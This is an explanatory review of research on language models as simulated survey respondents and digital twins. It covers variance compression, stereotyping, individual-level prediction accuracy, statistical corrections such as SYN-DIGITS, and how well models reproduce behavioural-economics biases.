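The researchers' instructions are part of the explanation. Verasight prompted the model to answer as it predicted the persona would. If nine out of ten people with the same traits say "yes", then "yes" is the best prediction for each of the ten. A model that always gives its best prediction will be right nine times and never answer "no".

Ordinary statistical models have this problem too. If people's known traits explain a share R² of the variance in their answers, the best predictions from those traits have only R² times the variance of the real answers. If the traits explain a quarter of the variance, the predictions have half the standard deviation of the answers, because standard deviation is the square root of variance.

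Researchers found the same thing in practice with a 2024 Taiwanese election survey. They gave language models some of each person's answers, had them predict that person's other answers, and compared the results with those of supervised models, which learn from real answers in the same population. The language models got 52% of the new answers right, within 6 percentage points of a random forest, a standard supervised method. Both kinds of model showed variance compression, so compression alone is not evidence that a language model misunderstands people.

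Researchers can restore the minority answers by predicting a probability for each answer and then drawing answers at random according to those probabilities, provided the probabilities are right. Hu and colleagues found that models trained as assistants predict distributions much better when asked to state percentages than when researchers read the probabilities the models assign to the next piece of text.

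That assistant training, called instruction tuning, is another likely cause. It lowers the entropy of a model's answers, which measures how evenly they spread across the options. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share saying yes. A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1, a 90/10 split 0.47 and a 99/1 split 0.08.

Hu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the two stages of training penalise different mistakes. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text, and the penalty for giving almost no probability to something that people do write can grow without limit. The later stage rewards good individual answers, so a model can concentrate on one popular answer with little penalty. For example, if the target is a 90/10 split and the model gives the minority answer zero probability, the first penalty is infinite, while the second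 is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. This is a simplification, because in real tuning the target comes from people's preferences between chatbot replies and not from a survey.

The evidence that tuning hurts simulation is weaker than this account suggests for questions that most people answer the same way. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after tuning and found that it improved scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed, but worsened them where people were most divided. The two effects balanced at an entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 75/25 split on a yes-or-no question, so a 90/10 question is in the range where tuning usually helped. The researchers estimate that tuned models' lower entropy reduced their scores by 1.7 points on average, while other effects of tuning, probably better instruction-following, raised them by 6.5.

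These figures don't show whether tuning preserves an answer given by 10% of respondents. The score penalizes errors on minority answers only lightly, as the 99/1 example shows. The comparison also mixes the effect of tuning with a change in method, because the tuned models stated percentages while the untuned ones supplied next-word probabilities.

Stereotyping can also remove minority answers. If a persona prompt mentions a religion or a party, the model may give the answer it associates with that label and ignore disagreement within the group. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites a benchmark in which language models treated identity as more predictive of attitudes than it is among real people. The answers of a minority within a group, such as religious people who reject their religion's teaching on some issue, would be lost first. There is a hint of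 this in SimBench, where scores fell when the prompt asked about a specific group instead of the general population. They fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are and 5.0 for political groups, but only 1.2 for gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the usual loss is probably smaller.

### Are group differences exaggerated or shrunk?

Pew found that simulated groups tended to differ more than real ones, as would be expected if models stereotype people. But *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models make groups look more alike than they are. The models kept differences in people's circumstances but reduced or reversed differences in attitudes, especially between people of different religious affiliations and ethnic origins.

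Both results can come from the same habit of choosing the most likely answer. Take two groups of equal size that differ by 20 points on each of two questions, and a simulator that gives everyone their group's majority answer:

| | Group 1, yes | Group 2, yes | Difference | Overall, yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question X, people | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| Question X, simulation | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
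| Question Y, people | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 80% |
| Question Y, simulation | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |

The difference between the groups grows fivefold on question X, where their majorities disagree, and vanishes on question Y, where they agree. On question X the overall percentage is exactly right, and so is the overall variance, because differences between the groups have replaced all the variation within them. Comparing only these two figures would therefore not reveal the error.

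A simulator can also shrink differences between groups even when it doesn't simply give the most likely answer. In the June 2026 Verasight test, in which the model stated probabilities, the results for simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too close to 50/50. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the population as a whole, where some of the groups' errors cancel out. Strangely, the model did not pull other groups that lean strongly to one side, such as Black voters, toward 50/50 in this way.

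This may be because the researchers used separate statistical models to assign each simulated person a party, an ideology and a past vote. If those assignments didn't preserve the links between the three, some simulated Democrats would be conservatives who had voted for Trump, and the party's average would move towards the middle. Race didn't have to be estimated because it came directly from the Census records.

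*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found both errors when comparing three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Depending on the topic, the models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. They also erased differences in reported access to services and other lived experience. In *Necessary for What?*, by contrast, differences in circumstances remained, so models don't seem to consistently get circumstances right and attitudes wrong.

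Overall, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the average is only available once a survey has been done. A model could also do worse than the average by getting the differences between groups right but the overall level wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models also reproduced the differences poorly.

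Accuracy was lowest for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Ratto warns about using such simulations for health and employment counselling. A developer who tested a chatbot's advice on simulated people would get the least reliable results for some of the people with the fewest resources to recover from bad advice.

Adding demographic details to a prompt doesn't guarantee more accurate answers either. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers from an American survey. Adding the details produced no clear overall gain in accuracy. Accuracy barely changed on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups.

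No single correction factor will fix all these errors. Halving every simulated group difference, for example, would improve the estimates for question X but not for question Y.

### Matching the answers but not the people

A simulation can match the real percentages on every survey question and still combine answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose 50% of a population trusts doctors and 50% trusts chatbots. Those percentages would be the same whether everyone trusted exactly one of the two, or half trusted both and half trusted neither. These two populations would probably respond very differently to a chatbot that contradicts a doctor.

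Kumagae and Kaneko devised a test for this. They treat each respondent as a list of answers to 100 questions. For every real person, they find the simulated person with the most similar answers and measure the distance between them. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which only the 5% of people with the poorest matches exceed. They then divide it by the 95th percentile of the distances between each real person and the nearest other real person. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as another human sample would. A higher ratio means the simulation leaves some kinds of people out.

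The comparisons are between real and simulated people with the same demographic traits. On American answers to the World Values Survey, six language models had ratios between 1.20 and 1.28. A crude baseline that drew each answer separately from the human percentages did better, at 1.16. A statistical model that also preserved the correlations between pairs of questions had a ratio of 1.04. These baselines had an advantage because they had access to the human answers and the language models did not. Their results still show that a good ratio is achievable and that the simulated answers lacked something present in the human ones.

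Correcting the models' percentages on each question to match the human ones lowered their ratios only to between 1.13 and 1.15. With stronger models, more reasoning and a fuller record of the person's earlier answers, some simulations matched or slightly beat the crude baseline, but none did as well as the statistical model that kept the correlations.

The models also failed in different ways. The people simulated by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B clustered around typical sets of answers, so less typical real people had no close match. On the voter survey, many of the people simulated by Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B were unlike anyone in the human sample. If someone in such a simulation appeared to be badly affected by a piece of advice, they might not resemble any real person.

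### Fielding the same survey again

For their discussion paper on silicon samples, Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr checked the consistency of survey results by running a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with real people and with simulated ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research centre's blog post about the paper, gives the main results. When the researchers asked a model to produce many respondents at once, the repeated waves passed 59% of the consistency checks. Producing respondents one after another raised this to 75%. Creating a varied set of personas first and then expanding it into a larger sample raised it to 86%, almost the same as the 87% for real people.

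Agreement with the human answers improved much less, and the average alignment score stayed below 0.50 in nearly all simulated conditions. A company that ran the best version twice could get matching results and wrongly conclude that it had measured what customers think.

Losing minority answers can make a survey look more reliable. In repeated random samples of 1,000 people, the share giving a 10% answer typically varies by about 0.9 points, and the share giving a 1% answer by about 0.3 points. A simulator that turns a 90/10 split into 99/1 will therefore produce results that vary about a third as much as those of a simulator that gets the split right.

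## Telling one person from another

Advice goes to one person at a time, so it matters who will follow it as well as how many will. A simulated population can't show who will, even if it gets every percentage right. Digital twins might, because each imitates a particular real person. But in the largest test so far, the twins' answers to new questions correlated at only about 0.20 with the real people's answers. They were barely more accurate than the answers the same model gave with no information about the person.

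### Five hundred answers per person

Toubia and colleagues collected the Twin-2K-500 data in four online surveys in early 2025. Of the 500 questions, 279 came from personality tests and 85 tested reasoning and knowledge. Another 48 came from experiments on judgement and choice, 40 asked whether people would buy a product at a given price, and 34 measured economic preferences such as patience. The other 14 were demographic. The questions therefore cover traits and abilities much more than everyday habits. The last survey repeated 88 of the questions at least two weeks after people first answered them.

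Researchers create a twin by putting a person's answers into the prompt as text (about 128,000 characters for the full set), followed by the new questions with the answers left blank. They instruct the model to answer as this person would, while "accounting for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

In the first test, Toubia and colleagues left the 88 repeated questions out of the prompts and had the twins answer them. They gave partial credit for near misses:

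accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers) / (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 has an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%. When people answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the ratio of twin accuracy to retest accuracy was 0.88. Even random answers were 59.2% accurate, for a ratio of 0.72.

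### New questions for the same people

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in September 2026), Peng, Gui and colleagues asked the same people new questions. They ran 19 studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and news sharing, and registered 164 outcomes in advance. Of the original participants, 1,784 took part, and each person's twin, running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The researchers then gave the model less information about each person to see how much the 500 answers had contributed.

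| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows is too small to distinguish from chance. The extra answers did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher. But a correlation of 0.197 means the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Even the model given no information about individuals reached 0.080, because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question and the model's answers changed with the version.

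The twins' averages were not very accurate either. They differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations, and a survey of fewer than ten real people would typically be as accurate.

Correlations were lower under some conditions that often apply when simulating advice. One was when one answer was more socially desirable, as "yes, I would follow that" often is. Another was when different people saw different versions of a question, as they do when researchers compare advice A with advice B.

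### 75% accuracy with a correlation of 0.2

Suppose 100 people receive some advice and 80 of them follow it. Their digital twins are asked to predict this, with the following results:

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twin follows it | 68 | 13 |
| Twin does not | 12 | 7 |

The twins are right about 68 + 7 = 75 people, so their accuracy is 75%. (For a yes-or-no outcome, the accuracy formula reduces to the share of matches.) The correlation is

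(68 × 7 − 12 × 13) / √(80 × 20 × 81 × 19) ≈ 0.20

The simulated uptake of 81% is close to the actual 80%. However, the twins predicted individual behavior less accurately than assuming that everyone would follow the advice, which would be correct for 80 of the 100 people. If a clinic made reminder calls to the 19 people whose twins didn't follow the advice, it would reach only 7 of the 20 who need one. That is still more than the four or so it would reach by calling 19 people at random.

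More information can improve the correlation without improving accuracy much. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins built from all 500 answers might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is still one point off for each. In the actual data for this question, the extra information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

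Ranking people correctly is enough to decide whom to call first, but predicting whether someone's anxiety will cross a clinical threshold also requires getting the level of anxiety right. Neither kind of accuracy shows whether a twin can predict how much advice will change what someone does. A simulator could rank people perfectly by how likely they are to exercise and still fail to identify those the advice would persuade, since many of the people at the top would have exercised anyway.

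### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the patterns are more tentative than the main results.

They call the first insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins differ too little from one another. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In one study, nearly all the twins answered that their father had only completed high school. The model seems to start from a default answer and adjust it too little for the information it has about the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from those of the model given no information about the person, and 0.252 away from the person's own.

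The second distortion is stereotyping. In a study of fees and surcharges, conservatives supported government regulation less than liberals did, and the twins of liberals supported it more strongly than liberals themselves did. As more general evidence, Peng and colleagues point out that the full twins' answers were closer to the demographics-only twins' answers than to people's. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both sets of twins come from the same model and give similarly narrow ranges of answers, so they would probably be close to each other even if neither relied on stereotypes.

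The third, representation bias, is a difference in accuracy between groups. Across all outcomes, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The advantage for moderates could be partly due to the narrow spread of the twins' answers. If a twin answers 4 on a seven-point question about regulation, it is right for someone who also answers 4 and three points off for someone who answers 7. The narrow spread is a weaker explanation for the differences by education and income.

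The fourth is ideological bias. The twins viewed both people and technology more favourably than their human counterparts did. For example, they were more accepting of hiring algorithms. In another study, participants rated the creativity of ideas from humans and from AI. When told the source of the ideas, the human participants gave lower ratings to the AI's ideas, while the twins gave lower ratings to the humans' ideas. Twins with this bias would probably be too willing to take advice from a chatbot.

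The fifth is hyper-rationality, meaning that twins show more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they simulate. They answered factual questions about fees and surcharges much more accurately than people did, despite the instruction to allow for human limitations. A twin like this would correctly interpret instructions that the real person misreads. Toubia and colleagues had already found a related problem with a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk. Taking the vaccine minimises the risk of dying, but about 45% of people refused it, compared with only 4% of the twins.

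Twins can still reproduce human biases that are well known from the literature. People often stay with a preselected option, and organ donation is the classic example. In the Peng study, people showed this default effect when choosing a green energy plan, but not for organ donation. The twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and none for green energy. The likely explanation is leakage, since the model's training data probably included the organ donation research. Testing twins only on famous experiments could therefore overstate how closely they match people.

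Experts don't seem good at anticipating these errors. The researchers asked 68 people, mainly academics, managers and students, to predict the effects in five of the experiments. The real effect on people fell within the 95% interval around the average prediction in all five experiments, but the effect on twins did so in only two.

### Why the interview-based simulations look better

The two teams scored their simulations differently, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the 85% ratio for Park and colleagues' original interview simulations and the Peng results.

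Peng and colleagues didn't retest people on the 164 outcomes. If people were as consistent on these as they were in the Twin-2K-500 retest, the twins' ratio would be 0.748/0.817, or about 0.92, which is higher than the 85% Park and colleagues reported. But the same calculation gives 0.91 for the demographics-only twins and 0.77 even for random answers. The two ratios also aren't comparable, because Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on survey questions, while this one gives partial credit.

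The two teams also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues note that the much higher correlations in the Park study are across questions for each person, whereas their own are across people for each question. Suppose people's average support for three policies is 6, 4 and 2 out of 7. If a simulator gives those three answers for everybody, its answers will correlate well with most people's across the three questions, but it can't predict who supports a policy more than someone else does. Zhang and Ma found the same pattern in their twins, with strong correlations within each person's set of answers and weak ones on individual questions.

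The questions were different too. In the Park study, people had often stated or implied their survey answers in the interviews. The Peng studies were more like Park's economic games, where the interviews helped little. Participants in the Peng studies answered questions such as whether a digital certificate raises the status of a luxury product, and those answers are hard to infer from a personality test.

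The difference between the two kinds of simulation is probably still real. The interview simulations beat guessing the most common answer by 11 percentage points, while the full twins beat the model that knew nothing about the person by only 1.4 points on Peng's more lenient measure. Interviews may contain more useful information than questionnaires, or the survey questions may have been easier to predict. To find out, researchers would have to test both kinds of simulation on the same new tasks.

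### Better profiles and statistical corrections

More text about each person doesn't necessarily help. Peng and colleagues found that a summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the full 128,000. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, reports that richer descriptions can make simulations worse by shifting their answers in a progressive direction.

Changing the model didn't help much either. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro did not significantly outperform GPT-4.1, though turning off most of the randomness in GPT-4.1's answers raised the average correlation to 0.232. These models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

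However, the 500 answers seem to limit what any model can do. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the same personal data plus up to 650 people's real answers to each new question. When it predicted the remaining people's answers, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of what distinguishes people on these questions must be missing from the 500 answers, hard to extract from them, or random. The twins did fairly well by comparison, since XGBoost needed about 180 people's answers to each new question to match the correlation they achieved without any. This is an advantage for advice that nobody has received yet.

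A different kind of data might raise the limit. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) proposes building twins from existing panel surveys, which cover subjects such as employment, family and how people spend their time. A record of how someone spends their time seems more useful than another personality score for predicting whether they will keep up a daily exercise routine.

*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses twins to learn how questions relate to one another. Suppose a company knows how 500 customers responded to 100 earlier suggestions and wants to predict their responses to a new one. It first asks the customers' twins about all 101 suggestions. It then fits a regression that predicts the twins' responses to the new suggestion from their responses to the earlier ones. Finally, it applies the regression to the real customers' earlier responses.

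In symbols, let T be the table of the twins' answers to the old questions, t their answers to the new question, H the table of people's answers to the old questions, and n the number of twins. After putting the answers on a common scale, the method chooses the weights β that minimise

‖Tβ − t‖²/n + λ‖β‖²

and predicts Hβ for the people. The first term is the prediction error among the twins. The second discourages large weights, and λ controls how strongly it does so.

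The twins can be wrong about individuals, as long as answers to different questions are related in similar ways for twins and people. For example, all the twins might be too enthusiastic about exercise. But if twins that accept advice about diet also tend to accept advice about exercise, the same may be true of people, and the regression can use that link.

On film ratings, the twins' average correlation with people was 0.349. Adding each person's ratings of other films to the prompt raised it to 0.406, while using those ratings in the regression raised it to 0.516. On the Twin-2K-500 data, Fan and colleagues tried 13 kinds of twin, and the best correction improved the correlation for every one. An earlier abstract of *SYN-DIGITS* reported gains of up to 50%, while the October 2026 version reports 11% to 417%. The 417% gain is so large because the fine-tuned twins started with a correlation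 of only 0.058, which rose to 0.299. That was the highest correlation of any corrected twins, and it is close to what XGBoost achieved on different questions. These gains are slightly overstated because the researchers picked the best of ten methods for each kind of twin after seeing the results.

The same approach can help predict the answers of a new person who has not answered any questions. It finds a way to combine the answers of other people's twins to match those of the new person's twin, then combines those people's real answers in the same way. Across six kinds of twin, this raised correlations by 18% to 176%.

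A separate version of the method corrects the overall distribution of answers, including answers that twins never give. It gives some twins more weight than others and adds imaginary respondents who each always choose the same option. For the film *Toy Story*, two thirds of the uncorrected twins gave four stars and none gave five, while a quarter of people gave five. The correction restored the five-star ratings, and across two datasets it reduced the average error by about half. But the imaginary respondents add the same share of each answer to every question, so if twins never report being harmed by advice, the correction can't show which advice harms people.

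To use these methods for advice, developers would need data on how people responded to many earlier, related pieces of advice. The methods also can't correct twins whose answers are unrelated to the people they represent.

Zhang and Ma compared twins with people using psychometric tests, which check whether a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to. More detailed profiles helped twins predict people's personality scores. The twins' answers also had the same broad structure as people's, but the links between answers and traits differed in strength. If the same is true of well-being questionnaires, a one-point improvement in a twin's score after some advice may not mean the same thing as the same improvement in a person's.

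## Behavioural economics: biases, games and over-rational choice

Following advice often means giving something up or taking a risk now for a benefit that may come later. People make well-documented mistakes in such choices, such as sticking with a failing plan because they have already paid for it, or putting off saving until next month. To forecast what people do with advice, a simulator has to make the same mistakes about as often as people do. Current simulated people often choose more sensibly than real ones, but they also exaggerate some human mistakes and reverse others.

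### From famous experiments to a less familiar game

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) reran four classic studies with simulated participants who differed only in title and surname. The largest models reproduced the known findings in three of them, including the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The fourth study asked participants to estimate obscure quantities. With newer models, including GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, even for the melting point of aluminium.

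In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) tested simulated people for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever option is presented as the current arrangement. In the 2026 revision, some models showed a strong bias and others barely any. A researcher simulating advice to switch pension provider could therefore get very different answers depending on the model. In another experiment, they asked the simulated people whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. For about half of the combinations of price and political views, all 100 simulated people gave the same answer.

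The original studies are famous, so leakage could explain some of these successes. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses a less familiar test, the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. Asking for 20 is safe, but if you expect the other player to do that, you should ask for 19. If you expect 19, you should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call the number of steps a player takes their level of reasoning.

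In the original experiment, 32% of 108 students asked for 17, 30% for 18, 12% for 19 and 6% for 20. Gao and colleagues had eight models play the game 1,000 times each in early 2024. GPT-3.5's choices varied more than people's, but the more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20. Manning and Horton later found in *General Social Agents* (2025) that GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of runs. This fits a pattern in the wider literature, described in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), of models becoming more deterministic as they become more capable.

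Asking for 19 isn't especially clever. Against the students, asking for x earns on average

x + 20 × (share of students who asked for x + 1)

Against the students, asking for 19 earns an average of 20.2 shekels, asking for 18 earns 20.4 and asking for 17 earns 23.0, so the students' most common request was also the most profitable. Against simulated players, 87% of whom ask for 19, the best request is 18. Someone who used the simulation to decide how to play against the students would ask for 18 and earn 2.6 shekels less than by asking for 17. The same kind of error could affect any advice whose value depends on what other people do, such as when to leave home to avoid traffic.

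The models also failed to respond to a change in the rules. In one variant of the game, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. In this version, 47% of students asked for 19, compared with 12% in the basic game. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played just as they had in the basic game. When a simulation is used to compare two pieces of advice, failing to respond to such a change is a more serious fault than getting the percentages wrong in one version.

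Gao and colleagues tried several ways to make the models' choices more human. Giving the models the demographic details of 143 real Americans didn't help. When given three example answers, the models mostly copied them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the published human choices did produce a human-like distribution, but the researchers believe it only mimicked those choices. In 75–100% of attempts, the models could recite the rules of a better-known game that tests the same kind of reasoning, but they could almost never recite those of the 11–20 game. The researchers suspect that memory explains some of the earlier successes.

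### Twelve classic tasks

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, compared the Twin-2K-500 participants with their published digital twins on twelve classic tasks. The twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini. Each effect is the difference between the average answers to two versions of a task, divided by the typical spread of answers within a version. For example, one version describes the options as gains and the other describes them as losses.

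Wang and colleagues also measured whether the twins could tell one person from another. If Y is a person's answer, Ŷ the twin's and T the version they saw, the individual-level correlation is

ρ = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T])

Subtracting each version's average means that a twin is scored on predicting who answers higher or lower than others who saw the same version, not on predicting the difference between versions. The table shows eight of the twelve tasks.

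| Task | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Individual-level correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing: the same options as gains or losses | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Price to buy something or to give it up | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 |
| Base rates: 30 or 70 engineers in a group | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.033 |
| The same saving on a cheap or an expensive item | 0.97 | 2.22 | 0.009 |
| Anchoring: a low or high number before an estimate | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
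| Outcome bias: a decision that turned out well or badly | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.025 |
| Sunk cost: whether money has already been spent | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Proportion dominance: share of a problem solved, or number helped | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

The twins predicted the average effect of framing almost correctly, but could predict almost nothing about individuals' responses. Suppose a chatbot tells some people that nine in ten patients recover after an operation, and tells others that one in ten do not. Twins like these might predict roughly how many more people would accept the operation with the first wording, but not which of the people who read that wording would accept it.

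The sunk cost effect has the wrong sign in this kind of twin, which is worse than having no effect. When people are advised to leave a course they dislike, the fees they have already paid tend to keep them going. In the twin, those fees would make leaving more likely, or at least would not make staying more likely, so the forecast would be most wrong for the people who had paid most.

Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. It could matter when a careers chatbot mentions a salary before the user decides what to ask for. Anchors barely changed the twins' estimates, probably because language models already know some of the answers. One anchoring question asks how many African countries there are, and three of the models Zhang and Ma tested gave the correct answer, 54, in 93% to nearly 100% of cases. Anchors might affect twins more on questions without a known answer,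 such as what salary to ask for.

The base-rate task tests whether people take account of how common something is when they also have a description of an individual. People typically give the base rate too little weight. The twins responded to it more than four times as strongly as people did. If a chatbot warns that most people who try day trading lose money, such twins would probably take the warning more seriously than the people they simulate.

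Part of that large effect comes from Wang and colleagues dividing the difference between averages by the spread of answers. Halving the spread doubles the effect even if the averages stay the same. Zhang and Ma report that some models often repeated the base rate stated in the question, which would leave very little spread. Too narrow a spread can therefore make simulated people look more responsive than they are on the original scale.

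On proportion dominance, by contrast, the twins' answers gave some information about individuals but showed almost no average effect. They could help identify who is keener on a proposal, but not which description of it would persuade more people.

Across all twelve tasks the median correlation was 0.028, and only two tasks exceeded 0.10. The study's practical question was whether twins could replace many human measurements, and these correlations are too weak for that. The median is also well below the average of about 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for the same kind of twin, although their figure includes differences between versions of a question. Some of the shortfall probably arises because a person's single answer to an unfamiliar puzzle is partly random.

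Newer models may do somewhat better. Wang and colleagues also tested how well models predict what American partisans think about each other. The average correlation rose from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4, but it fell slightly between two versions of Qwen.

### Usually too rational, but not always

The twins' effect was within 25% of the human one on only two of the twelve tasks: framing, and the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. Which biases appear also depends on the model. Zhang and Ma tested six other models on 16 effects from the same dataset, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most and was the only one to show a sunk cost effect in the human direction. None of the three DeepSeek models showed the framing effect that GPT-4.1-mini had matched well.

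In most of the misses, the models reasoned better than people. In one task, people repeatedly predict which of two outcomes will occur when one is more likely than the other. The best strategy is to predict the more likely outcome every time, which all the models did but only 30% of people did. With five of these models, only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins refused the hypothetical vaccine described in the previous section, again a far smaller share than among people.

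*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes, as a general explanation, that a language model computes the choice of a classical rational agent, while people add a correction to that choice. Simulated people would then be reliable only where the correction is small. This fits the vaccine and base-rate results but not the 11–20 game, where players in the classical equilibrium would ask for 15, 16 or 17 about 70% of the time and for 19 only 10%.

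It also doesn't explain why twins exaggerate some biases. People will go further out of their way to save a given sum on a cheap item than on an expensive one, and the twins' effect was more than twice as large. The same was true of the "Linda" problem, in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though this is impossible. Both are textbook examples, so the models may have learned from textbooks that people make these mistakes.

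Training offers a more specific explanation. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected records of about 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments. They tested how well models predicted these responses before and after assistant training or training in step-by-step reasoning. The extra training made predictions worse in almost every comparison, especially in experiments on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to give correct answers overwrites the human shortcuts it had learned from text.

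The gap widened with newer models but remained small. For Alibaba's Qwen family, it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. In SimBench, such training often helped, but the way of asking also changed. Greater confidence can't fully explain the gap, because tuning also changed how often the models' best guess was right.

Giving the models details about each participant, such as age, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores, hardly helped, changing the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. So a persona prompt that describes someone as 24 and anxious can't be relied on to make a model choose as that person would.

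### A saver who never lapses

Simulated people also respond weakly to time. Zhang and Ma had digital twins answer questions from a survey that ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date, or what was happening at that point in the pandemic, made little difference to their accuracy, even though they usually recognised the dates and events. For Google's Gemma 4, accuracy ranged only from 0.784 to 0.788.

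That experiment concerned calendar time. It did not measure patience, which matters more for much advice. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to put £200 into savings every payday for a year. In a standard economic model of temptation, a person multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by a factor β. Let giving up the £200 cost this person 200 units of enjoyment on payday, let the later benefit be worth 240, and let β be 0.7. The value of saving is then

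a month before payday: 0.7 × (240 − 200) = +28

on payday: 0.7 × 240 − 200 = −32

The person sincerely intends to save next month, but then spends the money. Someone with β = 1 values saving at +40 on both occasions and saves. If asked in advance, both would say they will save, so a simulator can predict the stated intention correctly and still mispredict what the person does.

Real people give in to temptation only some of the time. Suppose people plan to save £200 each payday, but on each payday everyone who is still saving has a 10% chance of stopping for good. After 12 paydays, 28% (0.9¹²) are still saving, and the average person has saved about £1,290. A simulated person who always takes the most likely action never stops and ends the year with £2,400. The simulator correctly predicts about 90% of savers' monthly decisions, but it predicts that everyone will save all year when 72% stop.

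The simulation would also be wrong about which advice is better. Suppose the alternative is to set up an automatic transfer, which cuts the monthly chance of stopping to 2%. Then 78% of people complete the year and the average saved is about £2,110, roughly £820 more. In the simulation nobody lapses under either piece of advice, so the automatic transfer seems to make no difference. A simulator will undervalue any advice meant to help people cope with weaknesses it doesn't simulate.

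### Giving simulated people the right weaknesses

Telling a model to be impulsive is easy, but telling it to be impulsive in the right way and to the right degree is not. Manning and Horton treat this as a fitting problem. They wrote ten prompts for the 11–20 game, most of them based on the theory of reasoning levels, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." GPT-4o played the game 100 times with each prompt. They then looked for the mixture of prompts whose choices came closest to the students', which means choosing weights w to minimise

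d(P, Σ wₖ P̂ₖ)

P is the distribution of human choices, P̂ₖ is the distribution that prompt k produces, and d measures the distance between distributions. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The prompt quoted above got a weight of 47%, and another prompt, which ranged from level 0 to level 5, got 34%.

Manning and Horton used deliberately silly alternatives to show that a good fit to one dataset proves little. Ten prompts, each telling the model always to pick a particular number, reproduced the students' choices perfectly but couldn't adapt when the rules changed. A mixture of historical figures, with 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar, barely improved on the plain model even in the original game. The theory-based mixture predicted the two variants of the game much better than the plain model did, without refitting.

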